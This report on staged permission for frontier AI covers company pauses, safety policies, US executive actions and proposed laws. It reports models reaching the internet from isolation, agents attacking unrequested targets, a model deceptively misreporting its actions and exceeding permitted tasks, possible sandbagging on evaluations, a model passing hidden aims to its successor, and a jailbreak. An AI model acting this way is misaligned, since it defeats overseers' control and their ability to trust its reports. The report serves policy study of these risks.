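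OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to the configuration error. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026) reports that after the July breach, OpenAI had removed many of the connections a model might use to get online, but kept some for measurements, logs and identity checks. When OpenAI set its own agents to attack the remaining services, they found weaknesses the company had missed in almost all of them.

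The company made several changes:

- It repaired the weaknesses, told its suppliers about them and blocked the route used in September at two independent layers.
- It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and will continue to do so until it considers its safeguards sufficient.
- A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.
- A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
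- Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out of the research environment, to find weaknesses before a model in training does.

The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, so Control Room doesn't shorten the time people take to decide. The automatic stop matters more for a repeat of September because it doesn't require anyone to decide.

OpenAI announced that training and internal use had resumed on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. That was three weeks after the pause ended.

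The gate therefore held, and OpenAI published what it had learned. Whether it had failed to learn in July depends on how broadly one defines the lesson, as with the fires on Starship. The shared software service and the domain name settings were different faults, but both let a supposedly isolated model reach the internet. After September OpenAI cut off live access, which closes the latest route and also protects against routes that nobody has found, as the FAA's larger closed area protected aircraft under Starship's path. By continually attacking its own systems, OpenAI can check whether the repairs work, but it still decided for itself that they were good enough to restart.

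### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI first suspected on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, making it the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

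GPT-6 Astra went on sale that same month, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). The Critical rating had required OpenAI to add safeguards and had kept many Astra training jobs paused until they met a new security standard, but it did not keep the model off the market for long. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that defined the rating, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). A company may have good reasons to revise its rules when a model reaches the top of the scale, but that is also when it has the strongest motive to relax them. Outsiders would need to compare the old and new conditions to tell whether OpenAI had good reasons for the changes or had simply relaxed its rules.

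OpenAI planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but cancelled it in late September. In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Kanchwala reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the tasks it had permission to do, and the other looked at how it reported its own actions. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026).

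Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible way to detect a decline, but a model can pass and still be unsafe if its predecessor was unsafe. A company could also retrain a model until it passed the two evaluations without changing how it behaves elsewhere. The cancellation would count as safety learning if OpenAI found out why GPT-6.1 had become more deceptive, changed the training that caused it, and got better results from GPT-6.2 on new tests of the same behaviour.

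Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company made it. The public was relying on OpenAI to run the right tests, report them honestly and accept the loss of a major product. A company with less money or a stronger rival might have decided differently given the same results.

OpenAI has begun to let outsiders check more of its work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published in November 2026, describes a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, four organisations that study AI models. Working from a secure workspace on site, they assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The terms cover how to settle disputes, when assessors may publish, and what conflicts of interest they must disclose. The public could use their findings to judge whether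 a decision to widen access was justified, though OpenAI's leaders still make that decision.

OpenAI argued in September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It would like these to become full safety cases, but calls that an aspiration because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Including the investigations is useful because a developer would have to explain its last failure when arguing for more training.

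At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that all developers adopt shared thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The early versions defined AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. If a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it with the security and safeguards for the corresponding level. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place.

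In May 2025, the policy led Anthropic to add stricter safeguards before releasing Claude Opus 4, because the company could not rule out that the model had crossed a weapons-related capability threshold. Anthropic has not reported stopping the training of any model because of the policy.

In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as the result of more than two years' experience. It said the old policy had pushed it to build better safeguards, but tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped, and one company probably could not achieve some of the protections planned for higher levels alone.

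The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July as version 3.4 and keeps the structure of version 3.0. It has three main parts:

- Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic separates from what it will do by itself.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for future safeguards. Anthropic reports on its progress but does not treat the goals as binding.
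- Risk Reports, which explain what dangers its models pose and how well its safeguards address them. Under version 3.0 these were due every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

In an appendix on competitors, Version 3.0 promised a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic might therefore go ahead with a dangerous model if a competitor was close behind, even though the danger to the public would be the same.

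Anthropic now mainly has to explain the risk before a step up, rather than meet a fixed standard. This could produce better evidence than a standard nobody knows how to measure, especially if outside reviewers see the parts withheld from the public. But the company's own leaders judge whether the explanation is good enough, and the policy no longer defines in advance what result would stop them. Anthropic withdrew a promise after experience with its policy, whereas the FAA made tests stricter for later aircraft after learning from the 777's early faults. Anthropic's reasons may be sound, but it also had a commercial interest in doing so.

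### Access to Mythos

Anthropic's clearest use of staged access came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The company stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction, which was a separate decision that Anthropic was free to reverse.

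The exposure limit depended on who the users were. This makes sense for a hacking tool, since one criminal could do more harm with it than a thousand security engineers. Choosing users this way also makes the first stage useful, because each repair lowers the risk of the next stage, whoever gets access.

Anthropic published a ledger of the flaws that its AI had found. By November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 per cent of the total were therefore marked as fixed, though the ledger may omit some repairs, and maintainers need time to make and distribute them. If a restricted stage is meant to let defenders get ahead, the number of flaws repaired is a better condition for ending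 it than the number discovered. Anthropic widened access without waiting for any published number of repairs.

### The executive order and export controls

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on frontier AI that set up a voluntary government evaluation of new models. The order explicitly rules out treating it as a licensing system or a compulsory review before release. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute, argues that in practice it has become "a licensing system in disguise".

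The main evidence comes from Anthropic's expansion of access to Mythos and to Claude Fable, its public model. After another private organisation reported a jailbreak of Fable (a way around its safeguards), the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it shut the models down for everyone.

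Fable returned weeks later, after private talks between the company and the White House. It had new safeguards and routed more requests to weaker models. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

This gate held more firmly than most of those the companies had set for themselves, but it was badly designed as a staged permission. It restricted access by nationality, although an American can use a jailbreak as easily as anyone else. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials, who had assured the company that it was safe. The government later justified the controls with verbal evidence, without a report from an expert evaluation. The new safeguards may well have fixed the problem, but without a public account of the fault, the repair and the test that Fable finally passed, other developers could not learn from the episode or know how to avoid similar restrictions.

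### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Trump's AI task force set deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

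Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply.

An audit of internal controls would be most useful for checking promises that outsiders cannot otherwise verify, such as a promise that staff will stop a job when an alert stays unresolved for 30 minutes. It could also reveal that a company had quietly dropped a lesson from an earlier incident, as NASA did after Challenger. It would be a weaker test of the models themselves, as the FDA found with medical software in its Pre-Cert pilot. An auditor who finds a serious problem cannot stop a release unless the company or the government has agreed to act on the finding.

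### The risk of political punishment

The Cato Institute's objection applies to any system in which officials decide when a model is safe enough. The institute expects large companies to gain influence over the regulator, and politicians to use the regulator against companies they dislike. It cites the FDA as a precedent, since officials there could order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons. The temptation may be greater with AI because models produce text and images, so a government could punish a company for its model's output about politics.

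Cato considers the present arrangement worse in some ways than a formal system such as the FDA's. The FDA follows an established process and must base its decisions on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Under the executive order, a company has no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. It may also face retaliation if it declines a review that is supposed to be voluntary.

The export-control episode supports the worry about abuse, but it is weaker evidence against having a gate. It happened under an order that ruled out licensing, and the government used a power it would have had even without the voluntary review. Cato itself wants Congress, which is already considering several bills, to pass a law that covers only significant risks, requires public reasons for each restriction, and lets companies and scientists challenge the restrictions.

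Jackson's argument about GPT-6.1 supports the opposing view. If the government can't block a release, the person who decides whether a dangerous model goes on sale works for the company selling it. Political bias is a reason to limit what officials may consider, but it does not make the developer a neutral judge.

A rule based on safety learning is more open to political misuse than one based on a simple count. An official could much more easily claim that an unpopular company had not learned enough from an accident than that an engine with a shutdown rate of 0.01 had exceeded a limit of 0.02. The regulator could reduce this danger by agreeing on the tests and the required results with each developer in advance, as drug companies register the aims of a trial. Independent assessors could then run the tests and publish the results, so that anyone could see if a refusal contradicted them.

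Smaller permission steps let officials impose narrower restrictions. California could bar Waymo from freeways and let it keep its other business, whereas the export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models completely. A narrow restriction does less damage if an official imposes it unfairly, but it also attracts less attention, so an official might use it more often.

Under a rule like the GMO directive's, a hostile regulator could also hurt a developer by leaving its request unanswered. A law could keep the developer at its current stage when the deadline passes, but let it ask a court to order a decision with written reasons.

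## Proposals to raise compute and release limits in stages

A court can order a regulator to make a decision only if a law specifies what the regulator must decide and on what grounds. Congress has not yet passed such a law for larger training runs or new AI models, but researchers, AI companies and members of Congress have proposed several. The proposals differ mainly in what they limit: the size of a training run, the release of a finished model, the way a company divides its compute, or the use of AI to build better AI.

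### A yearly calendar for training runs

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes that a regulator cap the size of frontier developers' training runs and raise the cap for all of them in January. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) The proposal doesn't specify sizes, so in this example the cap rises from 10<sup>26</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The table follows a model from Fenwright, the invented company whose agent deleted a customer's billing records.

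| Date | Fenwright | The regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Before January | Files a plan that predicts how the model will behave and states what would make the company halt the run | Registers the plan |
| 1 January | Starts training | Raises the cap |
| By 30 June | Submits the finished model | Treats all models submitted so far as if they had arrived together |
| July to December | Waits, and may look for faults in rivals' models | Runs its own tests, some of them perhaps secret, and gives outsiders limited access |
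| 31 December | May sell the model if it passes | Approves models that behaved as predicted and showed no sign of deception or other unsafe behaviour |
| The following year | Sells the model | Lets safety researchers study it and build new tests |

The shared deadline removes a reason to rush, because a company that finishes in February cannot sell its model sooner than one that finishes in June. Letting rivals look for faults also spreads lessons between companies. If Fenwright has taught its own agent to ignore misleading notes in files, it can show the regulator that a competitor's agent still obeys them.

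The cap rises again only after a model of the new size passes, but one pass raises it for every company. If Fenwright's model failed and a rival's passed, Fenwright could train a still larger model without having found out why its last one failed. The regulator could prevent this by raising the cap only for companies with an approved model, though that would help the leading companies stay ahead.

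Raising the cap every January also leaves researchers too little time to study the current models before larger runs begin, which is the purpose of the cap. Companies can start the next run the day after the regulator approves the last generation. Findings from the following months could improve the tests that begin in July, but they would come too late to change how companies set up their runs. Waiting six months between approval and the next rise would solve this, and each generation would then take 18 months.

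The prediction in Fenwright's plan comes closest to a condition based on safety learning. A developer that understands its models should be able to predict what a larger one will do. But a company could protect itself with a vague forecast, for example that the model will pass between 20 and 90 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The regulator would have to judge how precise a prediction was as well as whether it came true.

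### Better algorithms under the same cap

A cap on operations becomes less effective when developers find ways to get more ability out of each operation. People who commented on *Rolling Thresholds* considered this its main weakness. One feared a sudden advance that would let a company do existing tasks with a tenth or a hundredth of the resources. The company would then be tempted to use its new model internally and never submit it for approval.

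The proposal would end oversight of models two or three generations old, making it easier for a company to train an advanced model without having to tell a regulator. If the cap triples every year, a training run from two generations back is one ninth the size of the current maximum. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, a company could match the best approved models in a run of that size.

The reply in the same discussion is that regulators can probably measure compute and run agreed tests, but might not recognise an important new algorithm. Algorithms also have no simple unit of size. This is a good reason to start with compute, but it leaves the gap open. Companies can also improve a model after its main training run or give it more computing time for each answer, a gap the proposal itself lists. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of o1-mini, a small model that beat larger ones at mathematics,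 shows that this has already happened.

A regulator could test a few models from well below the cap every year. If they began to match the frontier models of two years earlier, the regulator could lower the size at which oversight starts.

Algorithmic progress is another reason to raise the cap regularly. If the cap stayed fixed for years while companies kept buying chips, they could apply a later advance to all their unused compute at once. Smaller, regular increases leave less compute unused.

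### A cap that never rises

Another comment raised the opposite worry. Every new model will be at least somewhat dangerous as AI approaches superintelligence (ability far beyond any person's), so a regulator with the power to refuse models might refuse them all, and the pause would never end.

*Rolling Thresholds* offers two answers to the concern that the limits could become a permanent halt. It suggests that a published timetable and a history of approvals could make this less likely. It also argues that a refused company faces only a delay, because its model becomes exempt after two generations. The second answer fails if no model passes, which is the case that worries the critic, because no new generation begins and the refused models never become exempt.

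Past approvals give developers little protection against a long pause, because a regulator that approved ten safe models should still refuse a dangerous eleventh. A law could help more by requiring the regulator to state publicly, with each refusal, what test results would have led it to approve the model. A long pause would still be possible, but developers would know what they had to achieve to end it, and the public could see if the regulator later changed its standard.

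### Approval before training and before release

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two gates for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and one before deployment. It bases the procedure on how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft, and it does not set a shared schedule.

To pass the first gate, a developer describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will grow during training, and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements for deploying it, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. An approved model comes with conditions on its deployment and instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

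Carpenter and Ezell's drug comparison raised the problem that nobody can test a model before it exists. *Certified Safe* partly addresses this by comparing the partly trained model with the developer's estimates. If the model can already do what the developer expected only of the finished version, the regulator learns that the developer understood it poorly before anyone has used it for real work.

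Requirements written during training can fit the particular model, but the regulator then negotiates with a company that has already spent a great deal on the run and wants requirements it can meet. The FAA turned down a similar request from Boeing and General Electric over engine faults.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that a complete list of requirements may be hard to write, and that tests are not yet reliable enough to show that a model meets them. Its compute threshold for deciding which models to cover may also become less reliable over time, for the same reason as the cap in *Rolling Thresholds*. A developer could also use an unapproved model internally, where outsiders would struggle to detect it.

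### Pausing, or dividing up the compute

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*. It sets out four options that the United States could adopt alone and suggests starting with the simplest.

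One proposal is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies would keep their income. They could also create training data before the pause for use after it, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

The pause would last until the government had other controls ready, so its length would depend on how quickly officials could find auditors and agree on their access, rather than on what developers had learned about their models. If officials were slow, a temporary pause could become a long one without anyone deciding to extend it. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing the auditors and settling their access in advance, which would reduce this risk.

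The second option sets minimum shares of compute for particular uses. For example, a company might have to use 70 per cent to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. That leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable, compared with the 50 per cent that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* takes as its starting point. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so the AI Futures Project treats the true figure as about 10 per cent.

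The publication requirement is meant to spare auditors from deciding which research counts as safety. A company that used its safety share to build a better model would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. But a company that had to publish everything might keep its real production code out of the experiments, which would make them less relevant to the models people use. The project would therefore start the share at around 5 per cent, allow some exceptions, and raise it once the rules seemed to be working.

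Companies could also game the customer share by paying another firm to produce training data with their models and then buying that data, or by training on records of customers' conversations. The project would ban both and give auditors the same access as employees.

A percentage limit also allows more research as a company grows. If a developer triples its total compute every year, then after two years 5 per cent of the new total equals 45 per cent of the old one, so the developer is doing nearly as much capability research as before the rule. Under the project's proposal, the government would measure what frontier models can do and adjust the shares, which would give developers a reason to make their models do badly on purpose. According to the project, auditors could usually detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks to see how well it can really do, and by checking the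 company's work for signs that it had trained the model to fail.

The shares would set aside resources for safety research without requiring companies to learn anything from it. A company could use its 25 per cent for experiments that taught nobody anything, although publication would at least let outsiders see that.

### Older models for AI research

The third option limits which models may be used to build new ones, and does not restrict compute. Developers could use AI for their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. A model that finished training on 1 March could be used for research from 1 December.

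Customers would then usually get a new model before the developer's own researchers could use it, the reverse of the early internal use that Kwon and Casper describe. Public use might reveal faults before the model helped build its successor. The rule would also delay any opportunity for a model to sabotage research or pass on its own aims to the next model. It has little downside if AI speeds up research only slightly, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly have less reason to oppose it.

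Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be useful, but developers could pass off other work as exempt. The AI Futures Project would drop the exceptions if they became too easy to abuse. A more basic weakness is that developers could move to the next stage after nine months even if nobody had looked for faults.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, though this period could grow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

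Fourteen days, about a twentieth of nine months, is long enough to rerun tests for known faults but leaves little time to investigate a new one. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 also lasted fourteen days, and another of its agents reached the internet the next month.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for acting now. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and agents in the Hugging Face breach attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take control of computers across the whole internet.

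Amodei also says he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. Researchers can learn much more from current models. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment research before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, when a limit begins matters as well as how long it lasts, because researchers could learn little from the models available under a cap imposed too early.

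Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. It calls a pause in development infeasible and undesirable.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race could protect its lead. This objection is strong against limits that companies choose for themselves, such as the 14 days, but weaker against a legal limit if the government sets the number of days and Anthropic's competitors can challenge it.

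### A monthly limit on risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth option would limit risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-like access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would cause a catastrophe, and the government would average their estimates. A company might have to keep its risk of permanently disempowering or destroying humanity below 1 per cent per month.

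The group prefers this option if the government can carry it out well, because it responds to what developers find. Suppose Fenwright catches a model trying to pass its hidden aims on to its successor. Fixed compute shares would allow Fenwright to carry on as before. Under a risk limit, the assessors would raise their risk estimate, and Fenwright would have to withdraw the model or add safeguards until the estimate fell. Fenwright could also go faster when it had good evidence of safety.

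The figure of 1 per cent rests on a series of guesses. The project supposes that, at full speed, AI would take a year and a half to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that case at 75 per cent, and estimates that a risk limit could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Dividing that risk among three companies gives roughly 1 per cent each per month.

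However, a monthly limit does not cap the total risk. If three companies each use their full 1 per cent every month and the risks are independent, the chance of a takeover within 18 months is about 42 per cent. If the companies are more cautious and take 30 months to make the same progress, the limit would allow a total risk of about 60 per cent. To keep the total at 40 per cent over that period, the government would have to lower the monthly limit to a little under 0.6 per cent per company.

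The project admits that even 1 per cent is extremely high. The FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Experience could not confirm the risk estimates either. Under the 3/*N* rule that applies to robotaxis, three companies would need 100 months without a takeover to show with 95 per cent confidence that each one's monthly risk was below 1 per cent.

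The scheme would therefore depend entirely on the assessors' judgment. METR already assesses risks at several companies, but its risk report gives no numerical estimates. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and a government hostile to a company could press them to find its models unsafe. A compute limit that applies equally to all companies would be harder to use against one of them. The project also warns that companies might concentrate on lowering next month's risk estimate and neglect safety research that takes years to produce results.

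### Rivals abroad

Limits on American developers do not bind Chinese ones. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China by four to eight months. It thought China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies rely partly on American algorithms and on distillation (training a model on a stronger one's answers). On this estimate, national limits could gain about a year, compared with years or even decades under an international agreement.

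One cycle in *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* also lasts a year. If every American model failed its tests and the next increase was delayed by a year, most or all of the lead could disappear. The proposal expects foreign companies to comply to keep their access to the American market, just as drug companies abandon products that the FDA will not approve. This could work for companies that want American customers, but it would not restrain a government that wants AI for its army or a developer that gives its models away. If another country jumped ahead, *Rolling Thresholds* says only that the plan would probably be amended.

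Amodei proposes lengthening the lead. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he published in June 2026, calls for a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. His September essay also calls for coordination with China on safety. A longer lead would make it easier to slow down, though the chip controls could make China less willing to cooperate.

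The AI Futures Project adds an argument based on the risk of theft. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state, so the faster they build powerful models, the sooner China may have copies. If they slowed down while improving their security, their lead could end up larger. The argument fails if companies slow down without improving their security, so a law that relied on it should require those improvements.

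The project would let the government relax the risk limit if China sped up. The appendix on competitors in the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy works in a similar way. Under both, a developer could be allowed to move to the next stage because a rival had advanced, even if nobody had learned more about whether that stage was safe.

### The three bills before Congress

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

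Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three proposals, in July. Its requirements varied with a developer's size. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it was meant to set uniform standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. Lori Trahan, who supported the original, has since revised it. Her version prescribes the least of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

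Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking, as under FRONTIER. MONITOR has the clearest approval requirement of the three bills, but it would not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face's systems.

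The broader SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which would give developers a reason to find and fix faults the regulator missed. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill includes civil penalties and emergency powers for serious and immediate dangers.

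SAFE is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, could require companies to follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. These inputs could include compute. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

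The bill's main weakness is its delay. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates coding, and they all want strict limits in place by that point. CAISI could use the 18 months to prepare tests and hire evaluators, but developers could develop several generations of models in the meantime.

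### What the companies have proposed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that outside experts test those above a compute threshold for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks. He also warned against fixed lists of safety requirements. In Anthropic's experience with its own policies, requirements that mattered little could take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the largest risks were missing from the list. This experience supports rules that the regulator can revise as it learns.

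The bill that Anthropic took to Congress sets a much higher bar for blocking a model. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Automated research, the fourth danger in Amodei's essay, is not on this list.

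Under a staged permission, a developer has to show that the next stage is acceptably safe, whereas under Anthropic's draft bill the government would have to show that a disaster is close. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are now. A regulator will seldom have proof of imminent harm from a model that few people have used, although a high threshold protects companies from the kind of arbitrary order that took Anthropic's models off the market in 2026.

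Independent evaluators that found an imminent risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient, as Ontario's driving schools did. The government could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators itself.

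OpenAI published its own blueprint in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a plan to turn recent laws from California, New York and Illinois into a federal law, prevent states from going further, and strengthen CAISI. These state laws, which Amodei describes as transparency legislation, make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Regulators could use such reports to see what developers had learned, but disclosure alone does not make the next training run or release depend on that learning.

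### Tests, waiting periods and learning

The table compares the proposals as they stood in early December 2026. For the bills and company drafts, the last column follows from whether a developer needs approval or the government can only block.

| Proposal | What it limits | What opens the gate | Who judges | If the judge is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* | Size of training runs, then sale | At least one model of the current size passes | Regulator | Models wait, though the regulator is meant to keep to the calendar |
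| *Certified Safe* | Large training runs and deployment | An approved plan, then passed experiments | Regulator | Developer waits |
| AI Futures: pause | All work on more capable models | Better controls are ready | Government | Pause continues |
| AI Futures: compute shares | Compute for capability research | Government changes the shares | Government, with auditors | Old shares stay in force |
| AI Futures: older models | AI used in AI research | Nine months pass | Auditors check the model's age and use | Gate opens anyway |
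| AI Futures: risk limit | Estimated risk per month | Estimate is below the limit | Outside assessors | Not specified |
| Amodei's legal speed limit | New models used to improve AI | 60 to 90 days pass | – | Gate opens anyway |
| FRONTIER | Release of dangerous models | No order to block | Independent organisations and the regulator | Release can probably go ahead |
| MONITOR | Release of advanced models | Approval | Independent organisations and the regulator | Developer waits |
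| SAFE AI | Internal and external deployment, and possibly the pace of development | Government standards met | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | Developer probably waits for the tests |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use of models that pose an imminent disaster | No order to block | Paid evaluators and the Commerce Department | Release can probably go ahead |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Mainly what companies may keep secret | No gate in the state laws it would copy | – | – |

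None of these proposals requires a developer to demonstrate safety learning before going further. *Rolling Thresholds*, *Certified Safe*, MONITOR and SAFE require a model to pass tests or meet standards. A developer could meet that requirement by understanding its last failure, but also by training a new model that happened not to repeat it. FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft require less, since a model can go on sale unless someone finds it dangerous enough to block. The nine-month rule and Amodei's speed limit require only that time passes.

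The AI Futures Project's risk limit comes closest to a learning condition, because assessors could lower their risk estimate when a company found the cause of a problem and showed that its fix worked. But they could also lower it because the company had written a persuasive report. Among the bills, SAFE leaves the most room for a learning condition. CAISI would set the limits on growth, so it could raise a developer's limit only after the developer had explained its last serious failure and shown in new tests that it had fixed the cause. However, the power Hashim and colleagues describe would not require this, and CAISI could instead raise every limit on a fixed date.

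## What economic models say about the speed of expansion

Raising every limit on a fixed date makes sense if people learn about AI's dangers just by waiting. It makes less sense if they learn mainly by running larger systems, or if safety depends on research that may not succeed. Economists have modelled each of these cases. A regulator can use their models to work out which beliefs would justify a slow expansion, but not how dangerous AI is.

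### Waiting for bad news

One reason to adopt a technology slowly is that its harms may come to light before most of the economy depends on it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that, in that case, adoption should start slowly and speed up later.

In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful. If it is, the harm appears at a random date, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. A school system that has built its teaching around chatbots might be one. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one, so more sectors can switch, starting with those where the harm would be smallest.

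In symbols, *μ* is the probability that the technology is harmful, given that no disaster has happened yet, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it is. The probability falls over time:

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

In the paper's example, the probability *μ* starts at 20 per cent and a harmful technology causes visible harm after 20 years on average, so *λ* is 0.05. One year without visible harm lowers *μ* only to 19.2 per cent, and 20 such years lower it to 8.4 per cent.

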